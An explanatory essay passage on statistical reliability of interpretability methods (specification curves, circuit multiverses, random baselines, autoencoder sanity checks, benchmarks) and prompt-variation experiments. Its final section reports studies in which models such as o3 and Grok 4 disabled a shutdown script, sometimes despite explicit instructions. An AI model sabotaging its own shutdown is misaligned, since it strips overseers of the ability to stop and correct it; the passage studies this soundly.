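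Later evidence on p-hacking partly supports both sides. P-hacking means trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. By convention, a result is significant if the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Without p-hacking or selective publication, we would not expect published results to bunch just above that threshold.

*Methods Matter* (Brodeur, Cook and Heyes, 2020) examined more than 21,000 hypothesis tests from 25 leading economics journals. Signs of p-hacking and selective publication were especially strong in studies using instrumental variables and, to a lesser extent, in difference-in-differences studies, which compare changes over time between treated and untreated groups. In an earlier version, based on 13,440 tests from 2015, they estimated that almost 25 percent of the marginally significant results in instrumental-variable papers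 were misleading. Randomized trials and regression discontinuity designs were much less affected.

The published study found no evidence that the five most prestigious journals differed from others, that revising papers for publication helped, or that things were improving. Brodeur and colleagues reported in 2022 that Kranz and Pütz had replicated the results after adjusting for rounding errors.

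The results for randomized trials favor Angrist and Pischke, but those for instrumental variables, which they also recommend, are less favorable. This is probably because an instrumental-variable study leaves more to the researcher, who has to choose an instrument, a way to measure it and a set of covariates. Patching and ablation are true experiments, but they also involve many choices.

### Specification curves

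Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson proposed specification curves to show how much such choices matter. The researcher lists every reasonable specification, runs them all, and plots the estimates from lowest to highest. A panel below the curve marks which choices produced each estimate, so a reader can see, for example, whether all the negative estimates come from one way of measuring the outcome. To test whether chance could explain the whole curve, the researcher can shuffle the treatment labels many times, recompute the curve each time, and compare the shuffled curves with the real one. A closely related method, multiverse analysis, reports results for all combinations of defensible data-processing choices.

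Independent researchers make different analytical choices. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) cites a 2018 study in which 29 teams used the same data to test whether soccer referees are more likely to give red cards to players of color. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds of a red card) to 2.93 (almost three times the odds).

### The choices in a circuit study

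A researcher looking for a circuit has to make at least six choices.

| Choice | Examples of options |
|---|---|
| Corruption | Swap the two names, use three unrelated names, add random noise |
| Ablation | Replace an activation with zero, an average or a value from another prompt |
| Metric | Logit difference, probability of the right answer, change in the whole output distribution |
| Threshold | How much of the behavior the circuit must account for |
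| Prompts | Which templates and names to use, and how many prompts |
| Discovery method | Patch every connection, or estimate the effects from gradients |

With only three options for each choice, there are 3⁶ = 729 specifications.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares two ways of corrupting a prompt. One adds random noise to the key words, as in causal tracing. The other replaces those words with similar ones, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". Earlier work using noise had found that GPT-2 XL recalls facts mainly in its early and middle MLPs, with a clear peak around layer 16. When Zhang and Nanda replaced words instead, this peak was barely noticeable. The peak with noise was two to five times as high, depending on how many neighboring layers they restored together.

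The two methods also found different heads in the name task. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When they measured effects by the probability of the right name, replacing words detected one of the three name movers and neither of the two duplicate token heads, while adding noise detected none of the name movers and one of the duplicate token heads. Noise also made L0H10, a head that normally helps detect the repeated name, appear to hurt performance. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts early layers by giving them inputs unlike those the model normally receives.

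The choice of metric also affected which heads were detected. With word replacement, logit difference detected both negative name movers, while probability detected only one. A probability cannot fall below zero, so if corruption has already made the right answer very unlikely, a head that further lowers that answer's score barely changes its probability. Zhang and Nanda recommend word replacement and logit difference, but they do not claim that results obtained with noise are illusory. On some arithmetic problems in another model, GPT-J, word replacement gave a more concentrated result than noise did.

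In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024), Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders tested circuits that researchers had already identified and found that faithfulness scores changed substantially with apparently minor details of the ablation. They concluded that a score reflects the researcher's methods as well as the circuit.

### A multiverse of circuits

These studies changed one or two choices at a time. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Ajay Mahale varied seven at once for the name task in GPT-2 small. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the systems' general logic, and circuits could supply part of this documentation. Mahale argues that a circuit is useful for this purpose only if a second competent analyst with the same model and tools would reach a compatible conclusion.

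Mahale registered the plan in advance and took every option from a published implementation. The grid has seven discovery objectives, seven kinds of ablation, four corruptions, four metrics, three thresholds, two sets of prompts and five random seeds. Two of the ablations don't use a corrupted prompt, so there are 5 × 4 + 2 = 22 combinations of ablation and corruption, and the total is

7 × 22 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 18,480.

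Every run with one of the discovery objectives crashed inside the software library, leaving 15,840 specifications. In 8,279 of these, no circuit (a subset of the model's 32,491 connections between components) met the threshold. The remaining 7,561 each produced a circuit.

A fixed program then converted each circuit into a short claim about whether the behavior depends mainly on early, middle or late layers, and whether the circuit is sparse, moderate or distributed. If a fraction p₁ of the specifications give the first claim, p₂ the second, and so on, the chance that two randomly chosen specifications disagree is approximately

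1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + p₉²).

This came to 73.2 percent. The most common claim was a distributed circuit in early layers, with 41.1 percent of specifications, followed by a sparse circuit in late layers, with 28.5 percent. Mahale had proposed accepting a claim for official documentation only if at least 80 percent of specifications agreed on it. Stricter versions of the rule required 90 or 95 percent.

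The circuits also had few connections in common. The median pair shared 4 percent of the connections that appeared in either circuit. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on about 60 percent of prompts, which is almost exactly what their success rates would produce by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015.

No single choice accounted for most of the disagreement. When Mahale compared only specifications with the same metric, 59.4 percent of pairs still disagreed. Fixing any other choice left the figure above 70 percent. Fixing the random seed, which determined the sample of prompts, lowered it by about a tenth of a percentage point.

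### How much of the disagreement is about size?

The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections, which explains much of the disagreement. A circuit with 10 connections and one with 10,000 can have at most 0.1 percent of their combined connections in common, even if the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one. About 18 percent of all pairs are like this.

Circuit size also affects the contradiction between early and late layers. Every circuit with 5,000 or 10,000 connections produced the same claim, evidently the early-layer one. If so, these circuits account for 2,692 of the 3,107 specifications that gave it. Random circuits with 1,000 or more connections also all produced a single claim, because a random selection that large involves every component in the model. The early-layer claim may therefore reflect a general property of large circuits more than how GPT-2 does the task.

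Mahale recognized the problem and repeated the comparison using only circuits of equal size. Disagreement fell to 27.5 percent, or 27.1 percent if the claim mentioned only the layers. For random circuits of the same sizes, the figures were 42.3 and 38.2 percent, so the discovered circuits carry information about the model. Without this adjustment, the discovered circuits had seemed less consistent than random ones (73.2 percent disagreement against 67.7 percent).

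The 27.5 percent figure includes the two largest sizes, where no pairs disagreed. Among circuits with 2,000 connections or fewer, about 45 percent of equal-sized pairs disagreed. The advantage over random circuits holds only up to 200 connections. At 500 and above, random circuits agree at least as often, because nearly all of them touch the same components.

The 73.2 percent figure is not a reliable estimate of the chance that two real analysts would disagree. The study has one author and covers one task in one small model, although Mahale has registered a replication on another model, Pythia-160m. The grid gives every combination equal weight, while real analysts probably favor a few conventional ones. The rule for discarding specifications also kept almost all of those that used comprehensiveness (how much performance falls when the circuit is removed) but only 22 percent of those that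 used sufficiency (how well the circuit works alone). As a result, comprehensiveness accounts for 52 percent of the results instead of 25 percent.

Some of the surviving circuits are also implausible as explanations. The smallest, with 10 connections, make up a third of the results and were right about 51 percent of the time, roughly the same as guessing between the two names. A careful analyst would probably reject them. But the grid also leaves out defensible options that the software library did not include, such as optimal ablation.

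Mahale designed the program that turned circuits into claims. Disagreement stayed between 70 and 77 percent when the boundaries between sparse, moderate and distributed circuits were changed, and fell to 57 percent when size was removed from the claim. In the simplest version, with only two possible claims, 39.5 percent of pairs disagreed. The figure therefore depends on the wording of the claims, but no version came close to general agreement.

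### Do different settings ask different questions?

Two specifications that disagree may both be right if they measure different things. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness, like denoising and noising, have different estimands. An analyst who tests the components of the OR circuit one at a time will find both important by sufficiency and neither important by comprehensiveness.

Researchers in other fields also use specification curves, and Nettle's *The place of sensitivity in your analysis strategy* advises including only specifications that test the same research question. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, ask when a choice is arbitrary and when one option is better justified than the others. A multiverse analysis that mixes good and bad options will exaggerate the uncertainty.

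Mahale's results give this objection some support. Fixing the metric, the choice that most clearly changes the question, reduced disagreement more than fixing any other choice. The random seed hardly mattered, and it doesn't change the question. A stricter test would fix the metric, ablation and corruption, because all three help define the estimand, and vary only the discovery method, prompts and seed.

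The objection holds for a claim limited to particular settings, such as that a set of heads accounts for most of the drop in logit difference under mean ablation with unrelated names. But calling these heads *the* circuit for the task implies that the answer doesn't depend on the settings, and the objection doesn't justify that claim. If a researcher's preferred settings and an equally reasonable alternative give different answers, the researcher has to explain why one of them is right for the question. This problem is separate from the non-uniqueness discussed above, where several explanations fit the results of a single test.

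### How many prompts are enough?

Once a researcher has fixed the estimand, the remaining uncertainty comes from testing only a sample of prompts and interventions. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats patching and ablation scores as averages over a stated population of both. Let θ be the true average of a score that always lies between 0 and 1, and let θ̂ be its average over n independent tests. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

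|θ̂ − θ| ≤ √(ln(2/δ) / 2n).

To estimate θ to within ε, the researcher therefore needs

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / 2ε².

For a margin of 0.05 with 95 percent confidence, the required number of tests is ln(40) / (2 × 0.05²) = 3.689 / 0.005, or 738. Halving the margin requires four times as many tests. If the researcher scans all 144 heads of GPT-2 small and wants every interval to hold at once, a simple correction is to divide δ by 144, which raises the requirement to 1,732 tests per head.

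The calculation assumes that the researcher chose n in advance. But people often check their results as they go and stop when the evidence looks strong enough, which is called optional stopping. Suppose a head has no effect and the researcher tests for one at the 5 percent level. A single test gives a false positive 5 percent of the time. If the researcher checks at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result, the rate rises to about 14 percent, and it approaches 100 percent as the checks continue.

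A confidence sequence solves this by providing an interval after every test, with a guarantee that all the intervals contain θ at once with probability at least 1 − δ. The simplest version in Asiaee's paper divides the permitted error among the tests, allowing

δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

after test n. These amounts add up to δ, however long the experiment runs. The researcher then uses δₙ in place of δ in Hoeffding's formula. After 738 tests, the margin is 0.109 instead of 0.05, and reaching 0.05 takes about 4,200 tests. In exchange, the researcher can stop whenever they like.

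Another version needs far fewer tests when the scores vary little. For each possible value m of the average, the researcher imagines a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets on whether each score Yₜ will be above or below m. The gambler's money after n tests is

Kₙ(m) = (1 + λ₁(Y₁ − m)) × … × (1 + λₙ(Yₙ − m)),

where each bet λₜ depends only on earlier scores. If m is the true average, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. The researcher can therefore reject any m for which that happens and keep the others as a 95 percent confidence set.

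Asiaee tested both versions on circuits for the name task in GPT-2 small. The score was the circuit's denoising effect as a share of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. For a circuit of 13 heads, the betting method needed 102 tests to establish an average recovery of at least 0.90, while the Hoeffding version needed 1,875. The score counts negative recovery as 0 and recovery above 1 as 1, so it hides cases where restoring a circuit makes the answer worse or overshoots.

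All five circuits in the experiment, which ranged from 3 to 13 heads, passed the 0.90 threshold with the betting method, so precise estimates did not single out one of them as the mechanism. Asiaee describes the method as solving estimation, not identification.

### Looking for failures without biasing the result

A researcher who finds a failure often wants to run more tests like it. This helps find weaknesses, but it biases an unweighted average of the scores. Suppose the stated population of interventions is 90 percent mild and 10 percent severe, and a circuit scores 1 under mild interventions and 0.2 under severe ones. The true average is 0.92. If the researcher draws half the tests from this population and makes the other half all severe, 55 percent of the tests will be severe and the average score will be 0.56.

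Asiaee corrects this by weighting each score by the intervention's probability in the stated population divided by its probability in the sample. In the example, mild interventions get a weight of 0.90 / 0.45 = 2 and severe ones get 0.10 / 0.55, or about 0.18. The weighted average is 0.45 × 2 × 1 + 0.55 × 0.18 × 0.2, which is 0.92 again. Drawing a fixed share of tests from the stated population prevents any weight from becoming too large. The researcher can change the sampling plan after each result, as long as they choose the plan for the next test before seeing that test's score.

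Such targeted testing can be slower to confirm a good explanation. In one of Asiaee's experiments, on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, targeted testing took 131 tests to establish a fidelity of at least 0.90, while ordinary random sampling took 64.

The same experiments show how much the result depends on the stated population. Asiaee simplified the network by keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer, then swapped the activations of randomly chosen units between images and measured how often the original and simplified networks still agreed. They agreed 99.0 percent of the time when each unit had a 10 percent chance of being swapped, but only 68.9 percent of the time when the chance was 50 percent. More tests would make both figures more precise but would not narrow the gap between them.

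## Do the methods give the right answer when it is known?

A result that is precise because it uses many prompts, and stable across many specifications, can still be wrong. To check a method's accuracy, researchers need a case where they already know the answer. In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde found such a case for the methods economists used to evaluate job training programs.

### LaLonde's test

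The National Supported Work demonstration trained Americans with very poor job prospects, including women on welfare, former prisoners and former drug addicts. Its evaluators randomly assigned about half of roughly 6,600 people to receive up to 12 months of training. Using part of this sample, LaLonde estimated that training raised later annual earnings by about $851 for women and $886 for men.

LaLonde then discarded the randomized control group and replaced it with people from two national surveys, the Current Population Survey (CPS) and the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID). An economist without a trial would have had to use data like these. The survey groups were very different from the trainees, as *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) explains. In 1975 the men in the program earned about $3,000 on average, compared with $14,000 in the CPS group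 and $19,000 in the PSID group.

LaLonde tried to correct for such differences with seven regression models. On the trial's own data, all seven gave similar answers. With the survey groups, they often gave large negative effects, with standard errors small enough to make the estimates look convincing. The estimates also varied widely between models, and testing how well each model fitted the data did little to identify the accurate ones. More elaborate models, which also accounted for who joined the program, gave estimates somewhat closer to the trial's result, but these still varied a lot.

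In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reached a more hopeful conclusion using only the men whose 1974 earnings were on record, for whom the trial gave an effect of $1,794. For each man they estimated a propensity score, the probability of being in the program given characteristics such as age, schooling and past earnings. They then compared trainees with survey respondents who had similar scores and discarded respondents unlike any trainee. Their estimates were close to the trial's result. But Jeffrey Smith and Petra Todd later found that such methods did not recover the trial's result in LaLonde's original sample of men.

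Imbens and Xu reanalyzed Dehejia and Wahba's data with newer methods. They also made trimmed samples by removing people who had no close counterpart in the other group. This removed some trainees, so the trial's own estimate changed too.

| Comparison group | Trial's estimate | Simple difference in earnings | Estimates after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPS, full | $1,794 | −$8,497 | All positive, several close to the trial |
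| CPS, trimmed | $1,911 | $1,483 | All around the trial's estimate |
| PSID, full | $1,794 | −$15,204 | From $4 to $2,420 |
| PSID, trimmed | $306 | −$1,505 | All negative |

Trimming brought the methods' estimates closer together, but in the PSID sample they all had the wrong sign. The standard errors there are large enough that chance could explain the gap between the estimates and the correct answer.

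The CPS results look much better, but they failed a negative control, a test where the effect is known to be absent. Training could not have changed earnings in 1975, before it began, yet every method that used survey groups found a large negative "effect" on them. The average for 1978 was accurate, but it hid errors about individuals. Estimated effects for men with different characteristics ranged from −$236 to $3,817 in the trial, but from −$5,667 to $7,102 with the full CPS group. Imbens and Xu conclude that this combination of trainees and survey respondents was probably an outlier.

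A method is more trustworthy when it recovers known answers under conditions like those in which people will use it, but one success may be luck. Some of the tests should have a true effect of zero, because a method that always finds an effect will appear to work whenever there is one.

### A dead salmon and an untrained network

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found small brain regions whose activity seemed to follow the task, because it did not correct for the number of tests. At the 5 percent significance level, about 50 of 1,000 regions that contain only noise will appear significant.

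Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, ran a similar demonstration on BERT, an early language model, after replacing its trained weights with random ones. They gave it 300 sentences from film reviews, each labeled positive or negative, and averaged each layer's activations over the tokens in a sentence. They found the directions along which these averages varied most and correlated each direction with the labels. Some correlations were significant at the 5 percent level, and a probe trained on the activations predicted the labels better than chance. A researcher who didn't know the weights were random might have reported that BERT represents sentiment.

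Méloux and colleagues deliberately left out any correction for multiple tests, and they expect that one would remove the correlations. It would not help with an effect that is well above chance but equally large in a random network. For this, they propose comparing the trained network with randomized copies:

1. Choose a score, such as a probe's accuracy, and compute it for the trained network.
2. Randomize the network's weights B times and repeat the whole analysis on each copy.
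3. Count the copies that score at least as high as the trained network, and call this number b.

The p-value is then

p = (1 + b) / (B + 1).

With 20 copies, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, if none of them matches the trained network. If one does, p rises to 2/21, or about 0.095. The test takes fairly little compute because it doesn't require retraining the language model.

An early version of the experiments compared BERT with 20 randomized copies of it. Sentiment probes on the trained model beat guessing at every layer, but at no layer were their results distinguishable from those on the random copies. For probes that predicted a word's part of speech, the results were distinguishable only in the middle layers.

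### What a random network still contains

Unlike the dead salmon, which could not see the photographs, a random network does receive the text. It gives every occurrence of "awful" the same initial vector, and the residual stream carries this vector to later layers. A probe can learn to associate the vector with bad reviews. Sentiment is then decodable from the activations, but it would be wrong to conclude that the network had learned to compute it.

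Whether a random network is a fair control depends on the claim. Méloux and colleagues illustrate this with probes that predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small language model. A probe could predict about 45 percent of the variation in location from the trained embeddings, the vectors the model assigns to tokens before any layer processes them. The researchers then made 100 copies of the model that kept these embeddings but had randomized layers above them. By the last layer of these copies, the share had fallen to about 38 percent. Probes on the trained layers did better, and at the last layer the gap was about 25 times the standard deviation among the random copies.

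Comparing the model with random copies, rather than with guessing, means that only the geographical information added by the trained layers counts as a discovery about the model. For a claim about everything the model learned, the right control would be a network with random embeddings. Researchers can also randomize a single block of layers, or compare the model with an earlier stage of its own training.

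Sparse autoencoders, whose learned directions are called features, raise the same problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained them on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomized versions of each. One version used the weights from before training. Two others used new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones; one of these also replaced the embeddings, and the other kept them. As a stricter control, they ran the trained model but gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector.

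To measure how interpretable the features were, researchers had a large language model read passages where a feature was active and write an explanation. The model then used the explanation to judge whether the tokens marked in a set of passages were the ones where the feature was active. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correctly marked passage ranks above a randomly chosen incorrectly marked one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgment gives 1.

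In the largest model, features from the trained network and its randomized versions had overlapping interpretability scores, while the noise control scored close to chance. In the smallest model, the randomized versions scored lower than the trained network. The explanations of features in the randomized networks may still have been correct, because many of those features responded to one particular token. In later layers, features responded to a wider range of tokens in the trained network but not in the randomized ones. The interpretability score did not reflect this difference.

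Part of the reason may be that language itself has a sparse structure. Suppose an input vector is x = Dz, where the columns of D are directions for different words or topics and most entries of z are zero. If a random layer multiplies x by a matrix W, the result is

Wx = (WD)z.

The directions have changed, but the same few entries of z are active, so an autoencoder can still find them. Real layers also apply nonlinear functions, and in small experiments Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks can make their inputs look even sparser. They claim only that a high average score is not evidence of learned computation, not that autoencoders learn nothing more from trained models.

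Random controls catch some of the errors described earlier. Flexible alignment maps fitted even untrained models perfectly, and the misleading direction in GPT-2's MLP had a counterpart when the MLP's weights were random. But passing such a test is only a minimal requirement, as Méloux and colleagues acknowledge. It shows that training affected the score, which is compatible with many mechanisms. The probes for moral content in OLMo-3 would probably pass, even though refusal in that model uses only part of that content. In the four-unit XOR network, both rival circuits reproduce the answers perfectly, so a comparison with random networks would not help us choose between them.

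### Autoencoders with known features

A harder test is whether a method can find something the researcher put there. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active in each example. They then trained four kinds of autoencoder, giving each the correct number of features and the correct average number of active ones.

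When every direction was equally common, an autoencoder called TopK, which strictly limits the number of active features, recovered 99.9 percent of them. The other three recovered almost none (BatchTopK found only 3 of the 3,200), although they reproduced about two-thirds of the variance in the data. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, TopK recovered 43 percent of the directions and the others 7 to 9 percent, mainly the most common ones. All four still reproduced about 71 percent of the variance, so this usual measure of quality did not reflect the large differences in accuracy.

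Earlier tests on artificial data had been more encouraging. Heap and colleagues, for example, found that an autoencoder could recover the true features almost perfectly if its penalty for active features was neither too weak nor too strong. Korznikov and colleagues note that previous tests typically used only about twice as many features as dimensions. Theirs used 32 times as many, which is closer to how researchers apply autoencoders to language models. With so many directions, very different sets of them can reproduce the same activations.

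Korznikov and colleagues used random baselines for real language models because nobody knows those models' true features. They trained ordinary autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and compared them with versions in which some weights stayed at or near their random starting values.

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
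| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row is an intervention, so causal tests can also fail to separate learned features from partly random ones. However, the baselines were also partly trained. In one version, each direction could move as long as its cosine similarity with its starting point stayed at 0.8 or above. Such a direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 with a real feature perpendicular to the starting point (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). Even when the directions were fixed, training could still adjust when each one became active. The comparison therefore shows that good scores on these measures are weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's features, but not that trained autoencoders are no better than random directions.

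### Compiled programs

Researchers who study circuits can also start from a known mechanism. Tracr compiles a short human-written program into transformer weights. Since the program specifies what each part of the network does, researchers can check whether a method finds the right parts. InterpBench, a collection of test cases for circuit discovery, includes many Tracr programs.

These networks are unusually tidy because Tracr stores each of a program's variables in a separate set of directions in the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. As a result, the effects of components usually add up. A component can interact with the rest of the network only if a later operation combines its output with something else that differs between the two prompts, as when the program compares two counts.

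Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured interaction effects in all 129 Tracr programs in the InterpBench repository. In 99 of them, every interaction was smaller than 0.00001. In the other 30, the interaction was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching a component changed the output.

Noising and denoising give the same results on programs without interactions, so a benchmark made of such programs cannot show that the two methods rank GPT-2's heads very differently. A method that ignores interactions can also get a perfect score on this benchmark. The CPS sample had a similar problem, because success there depended on conditions that the other comparison groups did not share.

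### The MIB benchmark

*MIB*, a benchmark from 2025, mostly uses ordinary trained models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Its tasks include the name task, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. One track tests methods for finding circuits, and the other tests methods for finding the activations that represent a given variable.

Since nobody knows the correct circuits in these models, the circuit track relies on faithfulness. Let m(C) be the logit difference when only circuit C is intact, m(N) the value for the full network and m(∅) the value when everything is ablated. Faithfulness is

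f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)).

Each method produces circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 percent of the network's connections to all of them. One of the track's two main scores is the average distance between f and 1 across these sizes, so 0 is best. Averaging across sizes avoids rewarding a method for a lucky choice of threshold.

The developers also trained a model to perform the name task using a circuit they had specified, so they could measure how well each method ranked the true connections above the others, again using AUROC. The table compares these results with those for GPT-2 small on the same task.

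| Method | Distance from full faithfulness in GPT-2 (0 is best) | AUROC on the planted circuit (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Patch every connection separately | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Estimate patching effects from gradients | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| The same, with average activations as replacements | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| Average the gradients between two inputs | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| Average the gradients between two activations | 0.03 | 0.81 |
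| Compare vectors without intervening | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| Learn which connections to remove | 0.03 | 0.74 |

Averaging gradients between two inputs (EAP-IG-inputs) did best overall across models and tasks, with several other methods close behind. But on the planted circuit, it did no better than a method that makes no interventions. Patching every connection separately gave the best score in GPT-2, but on the planted circuit it ranked the true connections worse than a random ordering did.

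The developers suggest that they may have used too few examples for exact patching, which is slow, and note that testing connections one at a time can miss their joint effects. Too few examples would make the ranking noisy, which should pull its AUROC toward 0.5, so the shortage may not fully explain a score of 0.28. The planted test also covers only one circuit in one model, and the random rankings averaged 0.44 instead of the expected 0.5, so differences of a few hundredths mean little.

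The choice of replacement activations shows how a benchmark can favor some methods. In the ordinary models, circuits found by replacing activations with those from a contrasting prompt usually scored better than circuits found by replacing them with averages. The developers expected this, partly because the benchmark also uses contrasting prompts to ablate components. On the planted circuit, where the score depends only on identifying the right connections, averages did slightly better (0.78 against 0.73).

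In the track on variables, distributed alignment search did best overall. In one test on Gemma-2, the variable was the position of the correct choice in a multiple-choice question. Patching the directions that distributed alignment search found gave the predicted answer 79 percent of the time, averaged across layers, compared with 56 percent for selected individual dimensions of the activation, 48 percent for selected autoencoder features and 43 percent for the whole activation. The lead of distributed alignment search is not surprising, because it was the only method that used the proposed variable to learn its directions. Autoencoder features generally did no better than individual dimensions, even though researchers designed autoencoders to find more meaningful units.

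All the methods did poorly at finding the variable that records whether to carry a one in addition problems such as 17 + 25. In Gemma-2, their scores were no better than chance. The developers suggest that the model may not use such a variable, or may represent it in a non-linear way that these methods cannot find. Tests on an ordinary trained model cannot settle which explanation is right, because nobody knows whether the variable is there. Testing the methods on a model trained to carry the one would show whether they can find the variable when it exists.

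## Can changing the prompt show why a model behaved as it did?

Many claims about a model's motives rest on experiments that don't examine the network's internals. A researcher changes the prompt, runs the model many times with each version, and compares how often a behavior occurs. Even if adding a sentence to the prompt stops an AI agent from sabotaging its own shutdown, the result doesn't necessarily show why the agent sabotaged it.

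Such an experiment easily identifies the effect of the wording. If Y is 1 when the behavior occurs and 0 when it does not, the effect of replacing wording w with wording w′ is

P(Y = 1 | w′) − P(Y = 1 | w),

and more runs will estimate both terms as precisely as anyone likes. The claim, however, is usually about a motive or belief that the wording is supposed to change, such as whether the model expects deletion. This requires an exclusion restriction like the one for patches: the new wording must affect behavior only through that motive or belief. An edit that changes several relevant things at once is a bundled treatment.

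Even trivial prompt edits can have large effects. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) describes a study in which changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the moral preferences that GPT models had seemed to hold. The new labels probably did not change the models' values.

### A price that changes the imagined store

Some companies use language models to simulate customers. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2025) asked GPT-4o mini whether a shopper would buy each of 40 products at eleven prices, from zero to twice the regular price. They also put similar questions to about 1,000 Americans. As the price rose, people bought less, but the simulated shoppers bought more at first and then less.

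Gui and Toubia then asked the model to fill in details that the prompt had left out. When the product cost more, the model also supplied higher prices for the shopper's last purchase and for a competing product, and a later expiration date. These details are plausible for real stores, but the experiment is meant to change only one price. Suppose a $1 increase lowers the chance of a purchase by 10 percentage points when everything else stays the same. If the model's output also reflects an 80-cent increase in the competing product's price, and this raises the chance by 8 points, the simulation will show a drop of only 2 points.

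Randomizing the price does not solve this. In an experiment with people, the customers exist before the researcher chooses a price, but the model generates a customer and a store in response to the price. Gui and Toubia attribute the problem to ambiguity in the prompt. It could mean what a customer would do if someone set the price to $5, P(buy | do(price = 5)), or what customers do when they happen to find the price at $5, P(buy | price = 5). These questions have different answers, so no model can answer both correctly from the same prompt.

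Specifying the missing details can also distort the results. Adding demographic information improved them somewhat, but when Gui and Toubia stated the competitor's price in the prompt about Coca-Cola, the simulated customers bought Coke if and only if it cost no more than the competitor. In another test, they increased the number of personal characteristics from 14 to 30 in steps, and the error fell at first and then rose. Adding a control to a prompt is another treatment because it can change the simulated customers' choices, whereas an economist can control for a variable after collecting the data without affecting anyone's choices.

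Their remedy is to reveal the design by telling the model that the price was drawn at random from a stated range. This reduced the error in every model they tested, by 1 percent to more than 60 percent. The new prompt was itself a bundled treatment, though, because it also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert who predicts customers' behavior. The remedy is also less suitable for studying a model's own motives, since telling a model that the experiment is about shutdown may change how it responds.

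### Shutdown resistance

The best-known dispute of this kind began in 2025 with an experiment by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behavior in AI systems. A model solves a series of math problems and runs a command to get each new one. Partway through, a message warns that the next request will trigger a script that shuts down its machine. The model can make the request, or it can disable the script and keep working. In the first runs, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script 79 times out of 100.

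*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) extended this to thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) summarizes the results for the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, which resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 percent of the time. When the user's prompt included an instruction to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67 percent when the instruction was to allow shutdown even if this interfered with the task, but it fell to 2 percent when the instruction was that allowing shutdown should "take priority over literally any other instruction".

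Models also obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. Schlatter and colleagues observed models interfering up to 97 percent of the time despite an explicit instruction not to.

These results show that wording has large effects, but they have at least three possible explanations. The model may value its own continued operation (self-preservation). It may have a strong tendency to finish tasks it has started, so that shutdown is an obstacle (task completion). Or it may have two conflicting instructions and no way to tell which matters more to the user (unclear priorities). These explanations make different predictions about how further changes to the experiment would affect the model's behavior.

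| Change | Self-preservation | Task completion | Unclear priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say that shutdown comes first | Resistance continues unless the order outweighs the motive | Resistance continues unless the order outweighs the motive | Resistance stops |
| Ask for shutdown after the task is done | Resistance continues | Resistance stops | Resistance stops |
| Say that shutdown means deletion | Resistance rises | Little change | Little change |
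| Say that someone else will finish the task | Little change | Resistance falls | Little change |

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried the first three changes on Gemini 2.5 Pro in a similar environment. They used a stricter measure than Palisade, counting the model as compliant only if it requested the next problem immediately. The model complied in 7 percent of runs with the original prompt and in 84 percent when the prompt said in advance to comply with a shutdown message. When the prompt made clear that shutdown took precedence over all other instructions, the model complied in all 1,000 runs. It also complied every time when the team added that the model would be wiped and replaced by a newer one, and when the shutdown request arrived after the model had submitted its answers. The clarified prompts also eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini.

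The team concluded that the resistance came from unclear instructions rather than a survival drive, but did not rule out a mild preference for survival. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.3 percent. That limit applies only to the one prompt and environment tested.

### What the clarifying sentence changed

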